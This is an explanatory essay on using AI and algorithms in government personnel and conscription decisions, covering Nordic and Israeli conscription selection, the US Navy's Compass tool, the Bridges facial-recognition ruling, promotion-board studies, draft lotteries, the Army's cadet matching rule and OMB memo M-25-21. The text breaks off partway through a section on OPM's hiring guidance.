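# AI in Government Personnel and Conscription Decisions: Safeguards, Legitimacy and Discrimination

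## The decisions at stake and the systems now used

Personnel decisions are an organisation's decisions about hiring people, placing them, promoting them and letting them go. Governments make many of them. The US Department of Defense alone employs more than 770,000 civilians, according to *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Crosby, Thompson and colleagues. Countries with conscription also make such decisions about people who never applied. They register young adults, examine them and send some to serve. A conscript is a person whom the law requires to perform military service, and an assignment is the decision that places someone in a particular post, unit or kind of service.

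Officials have long used computers to keep personnel and conscription records and add up scores, but people had to read the files. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, can now summarise, score or rank a personnel file in seconds. How much this matters depends on the decision and the kind of system used.

### Who decides what

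A civil servant's career usually involves five personnel decisions. At screening, a personnel specialist checks applications against the requirements of the post and rejects those that don't meet them. A manager, often with an interview panel, then chooses whom to hire. In most offices the posting comes with the job, but in a diplomatic service, for example, a central personnel office moves people between posts. A senior manager decides promotions or, in armed forces and some civil services, a promotion board reads service records and ranks or selects people. Dismissal normally requires a senior official and a set procedure, with notice and some chance to contest the decision. Countries differ in the details, but a named person or panel is accountable for the result at each step.

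The steps for a conscript are registration, call-up, examination, assignment and release. In Norway, much of the selection happens before service begins. Every 17-year-old fills in an online form about health, fitness, interests and wishes. Of the roughly 60,000 who answer each year, the armed forces call about 20,000 to an examination, and about 8,000 go on to complete their service. These figures come from *How should interest for carrying out military service impact the selection process?* (Strand, Fauske and Køber, 2022), a study for the Norwegian conscription authority. *Fra sesjonsplikt til verneplikt for kvinner* (Køber, 2016) describes the examination, which consists of medical and other tests and an interview.

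The armed forces mostly use a points system to cut the pool from 60,000 people to 20,000. They rule out some people for poor health, score each answer the rest give on the form, and call those with the highest totals. In 2020 the threshold was 217 points, and 18,450 people qualified by reaching it. The statement "I want to serve" was worth at most six points, as was a statement about being suited to service. The armed forces made exceptions for people whose education they needed or who lived in places that mattered to them, and that year they also admitted some women below the threshold to increase the number of women.

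Decisions about release also affect many people. Of the 11,391 people born in 1999 who started service in Norway, 7,806 finished it, and 6,098 of those then received a place in the home guard or the reserve.

In Sweden a single agency, Plikt- och prövningsverket, handles nearly all of the conscription process. Under an ordinance of May 2026 in the national statute book, Svensk författningssamling (2026), it examines conscripts, enrols them and places them in wartime posts. It sent questionnaires to just over 110,000 people born in 2007 and called 28,184 of them for testing, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The Swedish Defence Recruitment Agency calls 07s*. There are about 185 kinds of training. Conscripts may state a preference, but the agency chooses the training that best suits their results, according to its guide, *Mönstringsboken*.

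Israel assigns recruits in several stages. Recruits take medical and cognitive tests, including a computerised one called DAPAR, and many later spend a seven-hour day on teamwork and problem-solving exercises. They then rank three preferred positions, and the army's recruitment unit places them based on their profile, results and preferences, and the army's needs. Major Shani Goldis, deputy commander of a recruitment office, described these steps in JNS's *From first summons to enlistment day* (2026). Denmark weighs individuals much less at the call-up. It takes volunteers first and, Reuters reported, uses a lottery only to fill the remaining places.

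Unlike a job applicant, a conscript usually cannot turn down an unwanted post. The assignment also determines how much danger the person may face, since serving in the infantry during a war is usually more dangerous than working in a supply depot. An error can therefore harm a conscript much more than a job applicant, who may lose one opportunity among several.

### Three kinds of system

A **matching rule** is a published procedure that allocates posts using each person's ranked list of posts, each post's order of priority among people, and the number of places. The same inputs always give the same result, so anyone who has them can recompute the allocation. In one common version, everyone starts with their first choice. Each post provisionally keeps the people with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who move on to their next choice. The rounds continue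 until no one is rejected. A conscript who missed a place in the signals corps can find out exactly why, for instance that there were 400 places and 411 people with higher priority who wanted one.

A **statistical model** turns coded facts about a person, such as test scores and years of schooling, into a number, usually the estimated probability of some outcome. Its developers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know. In the Norwegian records, for example, about 70 percent of those who had said on the form that they wanted to serve completed their service, against 60 percent of the unsure and 50 percent of those who had said no. A model fitted to such records would give a willing 17-year-old a higher score. An official can see how much each fact counted in a simple model but needs special tools for a complicated one, though its list of inputs is still fixed and short enough to inspect.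 Because the weights come from past cases, they may reflect patterns that no agency would write into a rule.

Norway's points scheme sits between these two. People set the weights and the rest is arithmetic, so anyone with the data can quickly test a change before it is made. Strand and colleagues reran the 2020 intake after moving the six points for suitability to the wish to serve. The change was small, since people tend to answer the two questions alike, but in the rerun it brought in 909 new people and removed 705. Women made up 648 of those removed and only 22 of those brought in. Fewer young women than young men say they want to serve (22 percent against 41 percent among those born in 2002), so a rule that never mentions sex shifted hundreds of places from women to men.

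A **language model** takes in an official's written instructions and the file itself, including interview notes, doctor's remarks and school references. Software breaks this text into short pieces and runs them through a network with billions of numerical settings, which generates an answer piece by piece according to the probabilities it computes. The answer may be a summary, a score, a ranking or a recommendation with reasons. Developers arrive at the settings by training the network on enormous amounts of text, and no particular setting stands for fitness or the wish to serve.

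Of the systems now used, language models produce the output that is hardest to trace to stated criteria. An agency can list its criteria in the instructions, but this does not fix how much each one counts, as a points system would. Anything in the file can shift the answer, including a surname, a home village or the tone of an interviewer's notes. The same file may produce a different recommendation on a second run unless the operator has switched off randomness, and a supplier's update can change the results without any change in the agency's policy. The model generates its written reasons in the same way as its recommendations, so they can be fluent and relevant without describing what produced the recommendation.

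Human judgement is not transparent either. In 2019 a working group at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) recommended better routines for keeping traceable records of selection decisions made by people, partly to make selection fair. Still, a superior can question the officer who made a doubtful decision. A language model also has an advantage over the older systems, because it can use information that they ignore when it does not fit a coded field. An agency can keep some of that advantage by giving the model a narrower job, such as extracting from the file the facts required to apply a published rule, and leaving the allocation to the rule. An official can then check each fact against the page it came from.

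### What governments use today

Apart from the US Army's tools for promotion boards, the best-documented AI system for military careers is the US Navy's Project Compass, which recommends posts to enlisted sailors. The Navy has more than 200,000 enlisted sailors, who change posts about every three years. An official called a detailer makes each posting. Before an application round opens, Compass scores the available posts for each sailor on qualifications and stated preferences and emails the sailor a list. The list has up to 14 posts if the match is strong and as few as three if it is weak. According to MyNavyHR, the Navy's personnel site, sailors may apply for posts that are not on their list, and all "posting authority remains with your detailer." The site also says that Compass leaves out some factors, such as whether a sailor has a spouse in the service, which the detailer handles separately.

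Navy officials have given different figures for the scale of Compass. In April 2026 Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary responsible for Navy manpower, spoke of "a couple thousand" participants, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026). The article does not name the tool, but the pilot is very probably Compass. A month later Rear Admiral Jeffrey Heames gave a figure of 10,000 to 15,000 emails in an interview with Seck for *AI-powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving*. The figures may differ because Kohlmann was counting sailors who took part while Heames was counting messages sent.

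Kohlmann also credited the pilot with a 40 percent increase in the number of sailors staying for a second term. That figure deserves caution because he described no comparison group, and over the same period the Navy was running a separate programme in which commanders talk to sailors who are about to leave and offer them better postings. Heames claimed only that sailors who receive recommendations apply for three posts where others apply for two. This is more believable, but it does not show whether anyone ended up in a more suitable job.

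Compass draws on data that the Navy used to hold in about 100 separate systems. Heames calls its method "algorithmic pairing", and neither he nor Kohlmann described a language model reading service records. A poor match has mild consequences because a sailor can ignore the list, but it still has some effect because people tend to look first at what they are shown.

Military staff have access to language models. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon opened a version of ChatGPT to its personnel for work with controlled unclassified information, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. This category covers sensitive material that is not classified, and it can include personnel records. This does not mean that staff use the model to decide assignments, but an officer could put a personnel file through it without the service having decided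 to buy a system for that purpose.

On the civilian side, Crosby and colleagues found one use of generative AI that had reached the pilot stage. The US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's central personnel agency, was testing a chat tool that helps managers write the duty statements in job descriptions. The tool could affect hiring because job descriptions supply the requirements later used to screen applicants. The study describes résumé screening and candidate assessment as potential uses of AI. Its evidence is thin, consisting of a literature review and interviews with six officials.

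Conscription agencies provide even fewer examples of AI use. Sweden replaced its problem-solving test in May 2025, for the first time since 2000, according to the annual report of Plikt- och prövningsverket, but that does not show that the new test uses AI. Goldis described no AI at any stage in Israel. South Korea planned to examine about 250,000 people in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Military Manpower Administration Begins This Year's Conscription Physical Examinations for 250,000 Candidates* (2026). Its defence ministry uses generative AI, and the ministry's computing agency, 국방전산정보원, lists personalised services for soldiers and a chatbot for finance staff among its projects. Neither assigns anyone to a post. AI has come closer to the examination step in the United States, where recruits are volunteers. In September 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of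 AI in the medical prescreening of recruits, announced in the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Military Entrance Processing Command's Efforts* (2025).

There is no confirmed case in Norway, Sweden, Israel or South Korea of a language model assigning conscripts. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because armies seldom publish details of their software, and it has no bearing on Singapore or Ukraine, which also conscript. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) reported the views of an expert panel that met in 2022. Some members thought armed forces were already using AI to select people, and the group expected the larger effects within five to ten years, between 2027 and 2032. The panel made that estimate before most of the recent progress in language models, so the effects may well come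 sooner. Norway intends to increase its intake from 9,000 conscripts a year to 13,500 by 2036, according to AP's *Norway follows its neighbor Denmark in planning an increase in conscripted soldiers*, and an agency with 50% more files will be tempted to use software that reads them faster.

### An invented agency

No real case is on record, so the conscription agency described here, its model and its figures are invented. The agency places 20,000 conscripts a year, about as many people as Norway calls in for examination. 16,000 of the conscripts belong to the country's language majority and 4,000 to a minority. A language model reads each conscript's file, which holds examination results, a school record, an interviewer's notes and the conscript's own wishes. It then recommends a kind of service, with a paragraph of reasons. It recommends 5,000 conscripts for infantry, and an officer signs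 each assignment.

One conscript in four therefore receives an infantry recommendation. If the rate were the same in both groups, 4,000 of the 5,000 would come from the majority and 1,000 from the minority. An officer who wants to know why a particular conscript was recommended for infantry has the file, the agency's criteria and the model's paragraph, but no calculation that connects them.

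## Deciding whether AI should take part at all

A private firm that buys a poor hiring tool bears part of the loss itself, because the good applicants it rejects go to work for someone else. A conscription agency with the same tool does not lose recruits this way, and the law will send it a new intake next year however badly it placed the last one. People who want governments to meet a higher standard than firms before using AI on personnel files often start from this difference. They add that a military post can be fatal, and that the state may act only where the law allows, must treat citizens equally and must give reasons. Some of these arguments apply to every government job, and others only to people whom the state compels to serve.

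### Which duties depend on compulsion

The lack of a way out is unique, or almost unique, to conscription. An applicant rejected by the tax office can try the customs service or a bank. Some state employees are in between. Diplomats and sailors choose their careers, but a diplomat who dislikes a posting has no other foreign ministry to join, and a sailor cannot simply resign in the middle of an enlistment. Private employers can also unintentionally leave applicants without alternatives. If most firms in a trade buy the same screening tool, an applicant with a bad score will fail at all of them.

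Danger does not set conscripts apart as much as it seems to, because police officers and firefighters also risk their lives. But they applied for the work, whereas officials choose which conscripts will bear the risk. The size of that risk depends on the country and the year. According to *Recruiting Effective Soldiers* (Bingley and Lyk-Jensen, 2024), Danish soldiers go on foreign missions only if they volunteer, so a bad assignment there may mean no more than a few wasted months. An invasion would change that immediately, because conscripts would go to war in the posts they already had. An agency therefore has to judge its peacetime assignments by what they would mean in a war.

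The other three arguments apply to a clerk's job as much as to an infantry post. A public body, unlike a firm, needs a law that permits what it does. Discrimination law usually binds firms as well, but some countries also require public bodies to look for discrimination that nobody has complained about. A public body must also normally be able to justify a rejection to a court or an ombudsman, while a firm can often reject someone with little explanation. All three duties are more pressing under conscription, because a conscript who suspects unfair treatment can't leave.

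### The duty to look for bias

The clearest ruling on a public body's duty to check its software for bias is *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition cameras about 50 times at public events. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and alerted an operator to possible matches. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, sued. He lost in the lower court but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal.

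One of the three was the public sector equality duty, which obliges British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Nobody had shown that this software was biased, and the lower court thought that largely settled the matter. The appeal judges said this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to make authorities look for problems they might otherwise miss.

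The police pointed out that nobody acted on an alert until two people, at least one of them a police officer, had agreed to. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, especially with strangers' faces, and that the check gave the police no information about the software. A constable had also reviewed 290 alerts and concluded that he had seen no bias. White people made up 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the false ones. But he only had data on people who had set off an alert. The police deleted everyone else's image immediately to protect their privacy, so nobody knew how many women or members of ethnic minorities had walked past. Without that figure, nobody could work out how often the software went wrong for each group.

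A manager at the supplier said that the training data covered a wide range of ethnicities but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that the police could not meet their own duty by relying on it. It also did not matter that the project was a trial, since a trial is when an authority most needs the information.

The ruling is limited to procedure, so an authority that has looked properly may decide for itself how much weight to give what it finds. The duty requires reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible". The law firm Gowling WLG's note *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* points out that the equality duty does not bind private companies. But the judges' reasoning fits personnel decisions well, and in one respect a conscription agency has less excuse than the police had. The invented agency holds a file on each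 of its 20,000 conscripts, including the 15,000 whom the model did not recommend for infantry, so it has the figures that the constable lacked.

Bridges also won because the rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The same objection would apply to an agency that let each officer decide which conscripts' files to put through a chatbot. Bridges lost on proportionality because the Court of Appeal thought the effect on him was minor, given that the software deletes an unmatched face almost immediately. That reasoning would not apply to a decision that sends someone to the infantry for a year, because the effect is serious.

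### The need for a clear law

In Norway, the question of legal authority came up over a much less serious decision than a call-up. The welfare agency, NAV, has to decide by the 17th week of a person's sick leave whether to arrange a meeting with the employer and the doctor. The law requires the meeting by week 26 unless it is obviously unnecessary. NAV built a model to predict how long each person would be away, so that its advisers could skip unnecessary meetings. The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, reviewed the plan with NAV in its "sandbox", a programme that advises projects with few legal precedents.

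Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), the final report on the project, concluded that existing law could probably cover using the model to support an adviser's decision, but that the legal basis for building it was more doubtful. To train the model, NAV needed the diagnoses, sick-leave histories and free-text doctors' notes of a great many people who were no longer on sick leave. The law let NAV handle a person's data to decide that person's case, and it was not clear that this extended to training a model for other people's cases. If NAV had no right to build the model, it had no right to use it either. Datatilsynet advised getting a clear basis in legislation, partly because a bill goes through public consultation, which gives the project some democratic backing. This was guidance, and NAV remained responsible for judging the legal position.

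Datatilsynet also stated, as a general principle, that the more intrusive the processing is, the clearer the law should be. Assigning someone to the infantry is more intrusive than inviting them to a meeting, so it surely needs a law at least as clear. What the law has to cover depends on how the agency uses AI. An agency that trains a model on the files of past conscripts has the same problem as NAV. One that buys a finished language model and gives it only the current conscript's file avoids most of that problem, but it still has to show that its power to handle the file extends to processing it with a language model. Few existing laws will cover this explicitly, because their drafters were not thinking about machine learning.

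### How well human boards do

An agency could check for bias, obtain legal authority and then use AI, so neither case is an argument against using it. The main reason to use AI is how badly people do the same work, and the best evidence of that comes from American promotion boards.

Personnel boards are slow. Colonel Kristin Saling called the Army's board process "very ponderous" in DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023). Senior officers travel to Fort Knox and can spend weeks in a boardroom going through scanned files. Board members are also rushed. A Marine's file can easily run past 180 pages, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and a board member who keeps to the 12-minute benchmark has four seconds a page for a 180-page file. Some enlisted board members told researchers that the daily maximum should be lowered, for example from 225 records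 to 175. In a ten-hour day, 225 records allow 2 minutes and 40 seconds each.

In Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*, Major General Hope Rampy, who heads the Army's personnel command, complained that enlisted promotion boards must score thousands of records, including those of soldiers with no real chance of promotion. Her chief analyst, Colonel Tom Malejko, wants computers to screen out these soldiers early so that board members can spend their time on the strong candidates. The aim is reasonable, but screening out a soldier this way is itself a decision not to promote them.

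There is also good evidence that selection boards are inconsistent. Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 131 board members and staff for *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards* (2024), a study for the Pentagon. Members said they sped up as they found a rhythm, and one Army member said that even experienced colleagues were still working out how to vote when the real voting began. Members may therefore judge the first files by a different standard from later ones. In the Navy and Marine Corps, one member reads a file closely and presents it to the rest, and members admitted that some presenters are more persuasive than others.

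Evidence of bias is much more mixed. In 2020 the Army took official photographs out of promotion files, partly because of an experiment with two identical boards, only one of which saw photographs. According to Army Times' *Army ditches promotion photos* (2020), the board without photographs voted faster, its members' scores varied less, and women and minority candidates did better. RAND's *Striving for Diversity* also reports preliminary evidence that minority officers' promotion rates were higher after the Army removed the photograph and other identifiers.

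Eliezer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in minority officers' promotion rates, relative to those of other officers, when the Army and Navy removed photographs and the Air Force removed a code for minority status. They adjusted for rank, year, career field and existing trends. The difference in outcomes between minority officers with recognisably minority names and those with ambiguous names also disappeared once they controlled for background. The Navy removed photographs in 2016, restored them in 2018 and removed them again in 2020, and its personnel chief said that removal had hurt diversity. *The Effects on U.S. Navy Diversity with the Removal of Officer Photos* (Peralta, 2022) tested that claim and found no significant change overall. One of its models did show minority officers less likely to make commander without photographs, but Peralta's data lacked performance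 reports and he could not settle the question.

The Army's experiment had the cleaner design, but it compared only one pair of boards. The later studies cover thousands of real decisions. Names and pronouns stayed in the files, though, so these studies can't show what a fully blind board would do. Together, the experiment and the later studies suggest that photographs made at most a small difference. The question has stayed political. In July 2025 the Pentagon's leadership rescinded the 2020 order, and in April 2026 the Marines brought photographs back for boards that select people for command, training and education. Promotion boards still don't use them, in line with a 2021 act of Congress, according to Semper Admin's *MARADMIN 582/25*.

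The people Eliezer and colleagues interviewed thought the gaps between groups arose mostly earlier, in who got the good assignments and how commanders wrote their evaluations. If they are right, a language model won't fix the gaps, because it would base its scores on the same evaluations and reproduce their bias. Speed and consistency are therefore much better arguments for using AI here than fairness is.

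Software can also make boards more consistent without recommending anyone. *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that scores Air Force careers, giving staff a benchmark to compare with raters' decisions. A large gap is a reason to look at the file again. Because the raters decide first, this avoids some of the problems caused by reviewers' tendency to follow a machine's advice.

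### The case against

The Army's screening tool shows how a computer's error differs from a person's. Rampy told Task & Purpose that for four years the Army had used algorithms to decide which officers to invite to a selection board for commanders. One year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because of the way their branch words its evaluation reports, and staff had to add more than 30 people by hand. The following rounds were better, though staff still had to add a handful last year.

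A prejudiced officer does less damage than a model with the same prejudice because he handles fewer files. If ten officers shared the invented agency's 20,000 files equally and one of them marked down members of the minority, he would see about 400 minority files. The model would see all 4,000. Defenders of AI can reply that a consistent error is easier to find and can be corrected everywhere at once, unlike the prejudices of ten officers, but this is true only if someone is looking for the error. The Army noticed its mistake because a whole branch was missing from the list and people knew who ought to be on it. Headquarters would not know an 18-year-old conscript from a small village, so nobody would notice if he were left out of the signals corps.

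The second objection is that AI makes it unclear who is responsible. The officer who signs can say he relied on the recommendation, the supplier can say its product only recommends, and the agency can point to the officer. In *Bridges* the judges dealt with part of this problem by ruling that a public authority can't pass its equality duty to anyone else. A legislature could apply the same rule to the whole assignment and name the officer who answers for it. But that is fair to the officer only if he has the time and information to disagree, and agencies buy these systems largely to save time.

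Conscripts are not asked whether they want to serve, and they will not be asked whether a model may read their school records. Their lack of consent is a weaker objection to AI than it first appears, because they never agreed to be judged by officers either. The legislature consents on their behalf, but most legislatures that introduced conscription expected officers and doctors to make the decisions. The objection therefore comes down to Datatilsynet's point about a clear law. An agency can meet it by asking parliament to authorise the model, and if parliament would refuse, that is a good reason not to use it.

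Public opinion suggests that an agency shouldn't assume AI belongs in these decisions. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2023, 71 percent of American adults opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and about two thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help decide. The survey is over three years old, from early in the spread of language models, and it concerns jobs that people are free to avoid. Conscripts may object more strongly, or less if they think the alternative is an officer who favours people with connections.

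### Drawing lots

Before using a model, an agency should ask whether the decision needs individual judgement at all. A lottery is the oldest way to do without it. Bingley and Lyk-Jensen describe the one in Denmark, where men attend a test day when they turn 18 and about two thirds pass as fit. Those who pass draw a number. Every six months the ministry announces a threshold, and men with numbers below it must serve. Anyone who is fit may volunteer whatever his number, and volunteers get priority in the choice of service and place.

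A lottery treats people equally by giving each the same chance of being chosen. It also doesn't seem to have produced worse soldiers in Denmark. Bingley and Lyk-Jensen compared Danish conscripts and volunteers who later went on foreign missions, and found no significant difference in outcomes during deployment, such as being sent home early. Conscription raised the average test scores of the deployed force. But all the men compared had passed the same fitness test and volunteered for the mission. The comparison therefore supports using a lottery to decide who serves, but has little bearing on using one to assign roles such as tank driver.

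A lottery can also go wrong, as the United States draft lottery did during the Vietnam War. On 1 December 1969, officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, to set the order in which the army would call up young men. Staff had added the capsules to a box one month at a time, mixing as they went, so January's were mixed many times and December's hardly at all. When they poured the capsules into a bowl, the later months stayed near the top and tended to be drawn early. In a fair draw, each month's numbers would average about 183.5, but January's averaged 201 and December's 121. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which included 26 of December's 31 birthdays. A fair draw would have included about 16 or 17.

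The statistician Stephen Fienberg analysed the draw in the journal *Science* in 1971. He found a correlation of about −0.23 between a birthday's place in the year and its lottery number. A fair draw would produce a correlation that far from zero less than once in a thousand tries. The government let the results stand, but for the next lottery, in July 1970, it drew birthdays from one drum and numbers from another and had statisticians randomise the order in which staff loaded the capsules.

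The 1969 draft lottery was a bad procedure, but it was easy to audit. The numbers were public, so anyone who could calculate an average could find the bias within days. To find a similar bias in a language model's recommendations, an outsider would need the files, the recommendations and probably access to the model.

### A published matching rule

A lottery ignores what people want and what they are good at. The US Army has tried to respect both when it assigns new officers to branches such as infantry or signals. It uses a matching rule for cadets from its academy at West Point and from ordinary universities, who together make up 70 percent of new officers. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, describe how they redesigned the rule with the Army. The new rule was meant to keep officers in the service for longer, match talent to branches, and maintain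 cadets' trust in the process.

Each branch ranks the cadets, starting from an order-of-merit list that combines academic, physical and military scores. Since the class of 2020, the branch has also sorted cadets into high, middle and low tiers. To keep officers longer, the Army gives cadets who offer to serve extra years higher priority for a limited share of a branch's places, which was 35 percent for West Point's class of 2021.

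The 2020 version handled this trade badly. Cadets ranked the branches and separately marked those for which they would serve longer. The rule sometimes required extra years from cadets who would have got the place without them. It did this nearly four times as often as the rule it replaced. An offer of longer service could also improve a cadet's chances at ordinary places, where it wasn't supposed to count. Cadets therefore had reason to hide what they wanted. Surveys suggested that this was damaging trust, and West Point's leaders decided to change the rule.

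Under the new rule cadets rank combinations of a branch and a length of service. A small invented case shows how it works. Signals has two places, one of which is open to offers of longer service, and infantry has one. Both branches rank Ana first, Ben second and Cal third, and the three cadets submit these lists:

| Cadet | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Signals, normal term | Infantry, normal term | |
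| Ben | Signals, normal term | Infantry, normal term | Signals, longer term |
| Cal | Signals, normal term | Signals, longer term | Infantry, normal term |

In the first round the computer enters all three for signals at the normal term. Signals provisionally keeps Ana and Ben, who rank highest, and rejects Cal. In the second round the computer enters Cal for signals at the longer term. One signals place is open to longer-term offers, and for that place Cal's offer counts for more than Ben's better rank, so Cal replaces him. In the third round Ben goes to infantry, which has a free place, and the process ends. Ana serves a normal term in signals because she never needed to offer a longer one.

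Ben can see why he lost and what he could have done about it. If he had listed the longer term in signals above infantry, he would have matched Cal's offer and won the signals place on rank, and Cal would have gone to infantry. He had no reason to misstate his wishes, since he did prefer the normal term in infantry to the longer term in signals.

How much an offer of longer service counts is a separate setting that the Army can change and anyone can argue about. Suppose the signals branch had put Ben in its high tier and Cal in its middle tier, and only Cal had offered to serve longer. Under the policy for the class of 2020, such an offer beat only cadets in the same tier, so Ben would have kept his place. For 2021, the Army let an offer from a middle-tier cadet beat everyone who had not made one, so Cal would have won. The Army openly chose to give extra years of service more weight than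 the branch's preference for Ben. Greenberg and colleagues also wrote the Army's aims as formal conditions and proved that only one combination of allocation procedure and priority policy satisfies them all. An agency that gives a language model a paragraph of instructions can't produce a comparable proof.

The matching rule also has weaknesses. The National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Air Force Human Capital Management* (2021), by a committee that advised the Air Force, warns that this kind of matching can leave people with posts they would all be happy to swap. The Air Force also let assignment teams change the computer's result by hand, after which nobody can reproduce it from the published rule. Matching still depends on judgement, because somebody has to rank the people. The branches' tiers are opinions, and a conscription agency could rank people with a language model and bring back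 every problem the rule was meant to avoid.

Assigning conscripts is a harder problem than assigning West Point cadets, who volunteered and many of whom want to join the infantry. If most conscripts rank infantry last and the agency gives priority by test scores, the infantry will fill up with those who scored lowest. In the invented agency, those could well be members of the language minority who took the tests in their second language. They would be sent to the most dangerous posts even though the rule was fully transparent.

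The agency could avoid this by setting a fitness standard for infantry, drawing the 5,000 by lot from everyone who met it, and placing the other 15,000 with a matching rule. If all 20,000 met the standard, the minority's share of the infantry places would fall between about 950 and 1,050 in 19 draws out of 20. But the lot would send some gifted mechanics and interpreters to the infantry. A language model might prevent some of these placements by finding talents in the files that the tests had missed. To justify using it, the agency would have to show that the model finds such talents, and that it finds them as readily in a minority conscript's file as in anyone else's.

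## Finding the rules for civilian staff decisions

An agency that wants to use AI in personnel work next has to find out which rules apply. For civilian staff, this depends less on the software than on its role in a decision, which the United States, the European Union and Canada each assess differently. Suppose the invented conscription agency also needs 30 civilian clerks and receives 1,200 applications. It could use a language model to draft the job notice, summarise the applications, score the candidates and, a year later, recommend which clerks should move to another office.

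### High-impact AI in the United States

The main American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. It binds nearly all federal agencies, including the military departments, but does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

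The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, safety and access to employment. Rejecting a job applicant plainly has such an effect, so the question is nearly always whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision. OMB did not define the phrase, but it wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a manager who gave equal weight to a model's score and an interview would presumably have two principal bases.

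OMB also lists purposes for which it presumes AI to be high-impact. For federal employment, the list covers pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, termination, recommendations for discipline, adjustments for disabled workers, and the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams. To set aside the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must normally publish a summary of the official's conclusion, which the Chief AI Officer can reverse at any time.

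The presumption is weaker than it looks, because it applies to listed uses in which the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is already the test in the definition. OMB also accepts that an agency can build AI into a hiring process without its output being a principal basis for any decision. But it says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, so an official's final approval does not by itself exempt the use.

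M-25-21 does not cover some of the older systems. OMB does not consider any system too simple to count as AI, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The memo therefore covers even a crude statistical model fitted to past hires, but not a published matching rule like the one the Army uses for cadets.

### The minimum practices and the ways out

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

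1. It tests the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions, and plans how to reduce the risks. If the supplier keeps the model and its code private, the agency has to test from outside, for example by sending queries and studying the answers.
2. It completes an impact assessment, a written study of whom the system may harm and what the agency will do about it. The assessment also covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named person signs to accept the risk.
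3. It monitors the system in use for harmful effects, including possible violations of civil rights law, and for changes in the system or its setting.
4. It trains the people who operate the system to interpret its output, and assesses them.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An existing appeals process will do.
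7. It lets users and the public comment on the system, and takes their comments into account.

An agency that does not meet these practices must safely stop using the system. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the list with its Biden-era predecessor, which required agencies to announce such systems to the public in plain language, notify the people affected and offer a way to opt out. M-25-21 dropped all three requirements. The loss of notice weakens the sixth practice in particular, because an applicant who does not know that a model processed her file has little reason to ask for a human review.

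The rules allow two exceptions. A Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. A small, short pilot is also exempt if the Chief AI Officer has approved it. The people involved in the pilot should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

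Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that their progress varied. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its compliance for 90 high-impact uses in operation and pulled back four others. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The Department of Energy reclassified two general-purpose Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

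Waivers were very rare. The one that FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Reclassifying a use as not high-impact is easier than getting a waiver, since it takes one written explanation with no annual renewal. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had presumed 110 of the roughly 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory to be high-impact and then decided that they were not. The inventory covers all federal work except defence and intelligence, so only some of the 110 will concern personnel.

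### How the personnel agency reads the test

On 27 August 2026 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sent agency heads an interpretation of how M-25-21 applies to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) is meant to get agencies to use more AI. OPM consulted OMB, but OPM's views are not official OMB determinations. M-25-21 prevails in any conflict, and each agency remains responsible for its own classifications.

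An agency following the memo first checks whether its use of AI is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. It then asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and finally checks which other laws apply. If the agency concludes that the use is not high-impact, an official gives the Chief AI Officer a written explanation.

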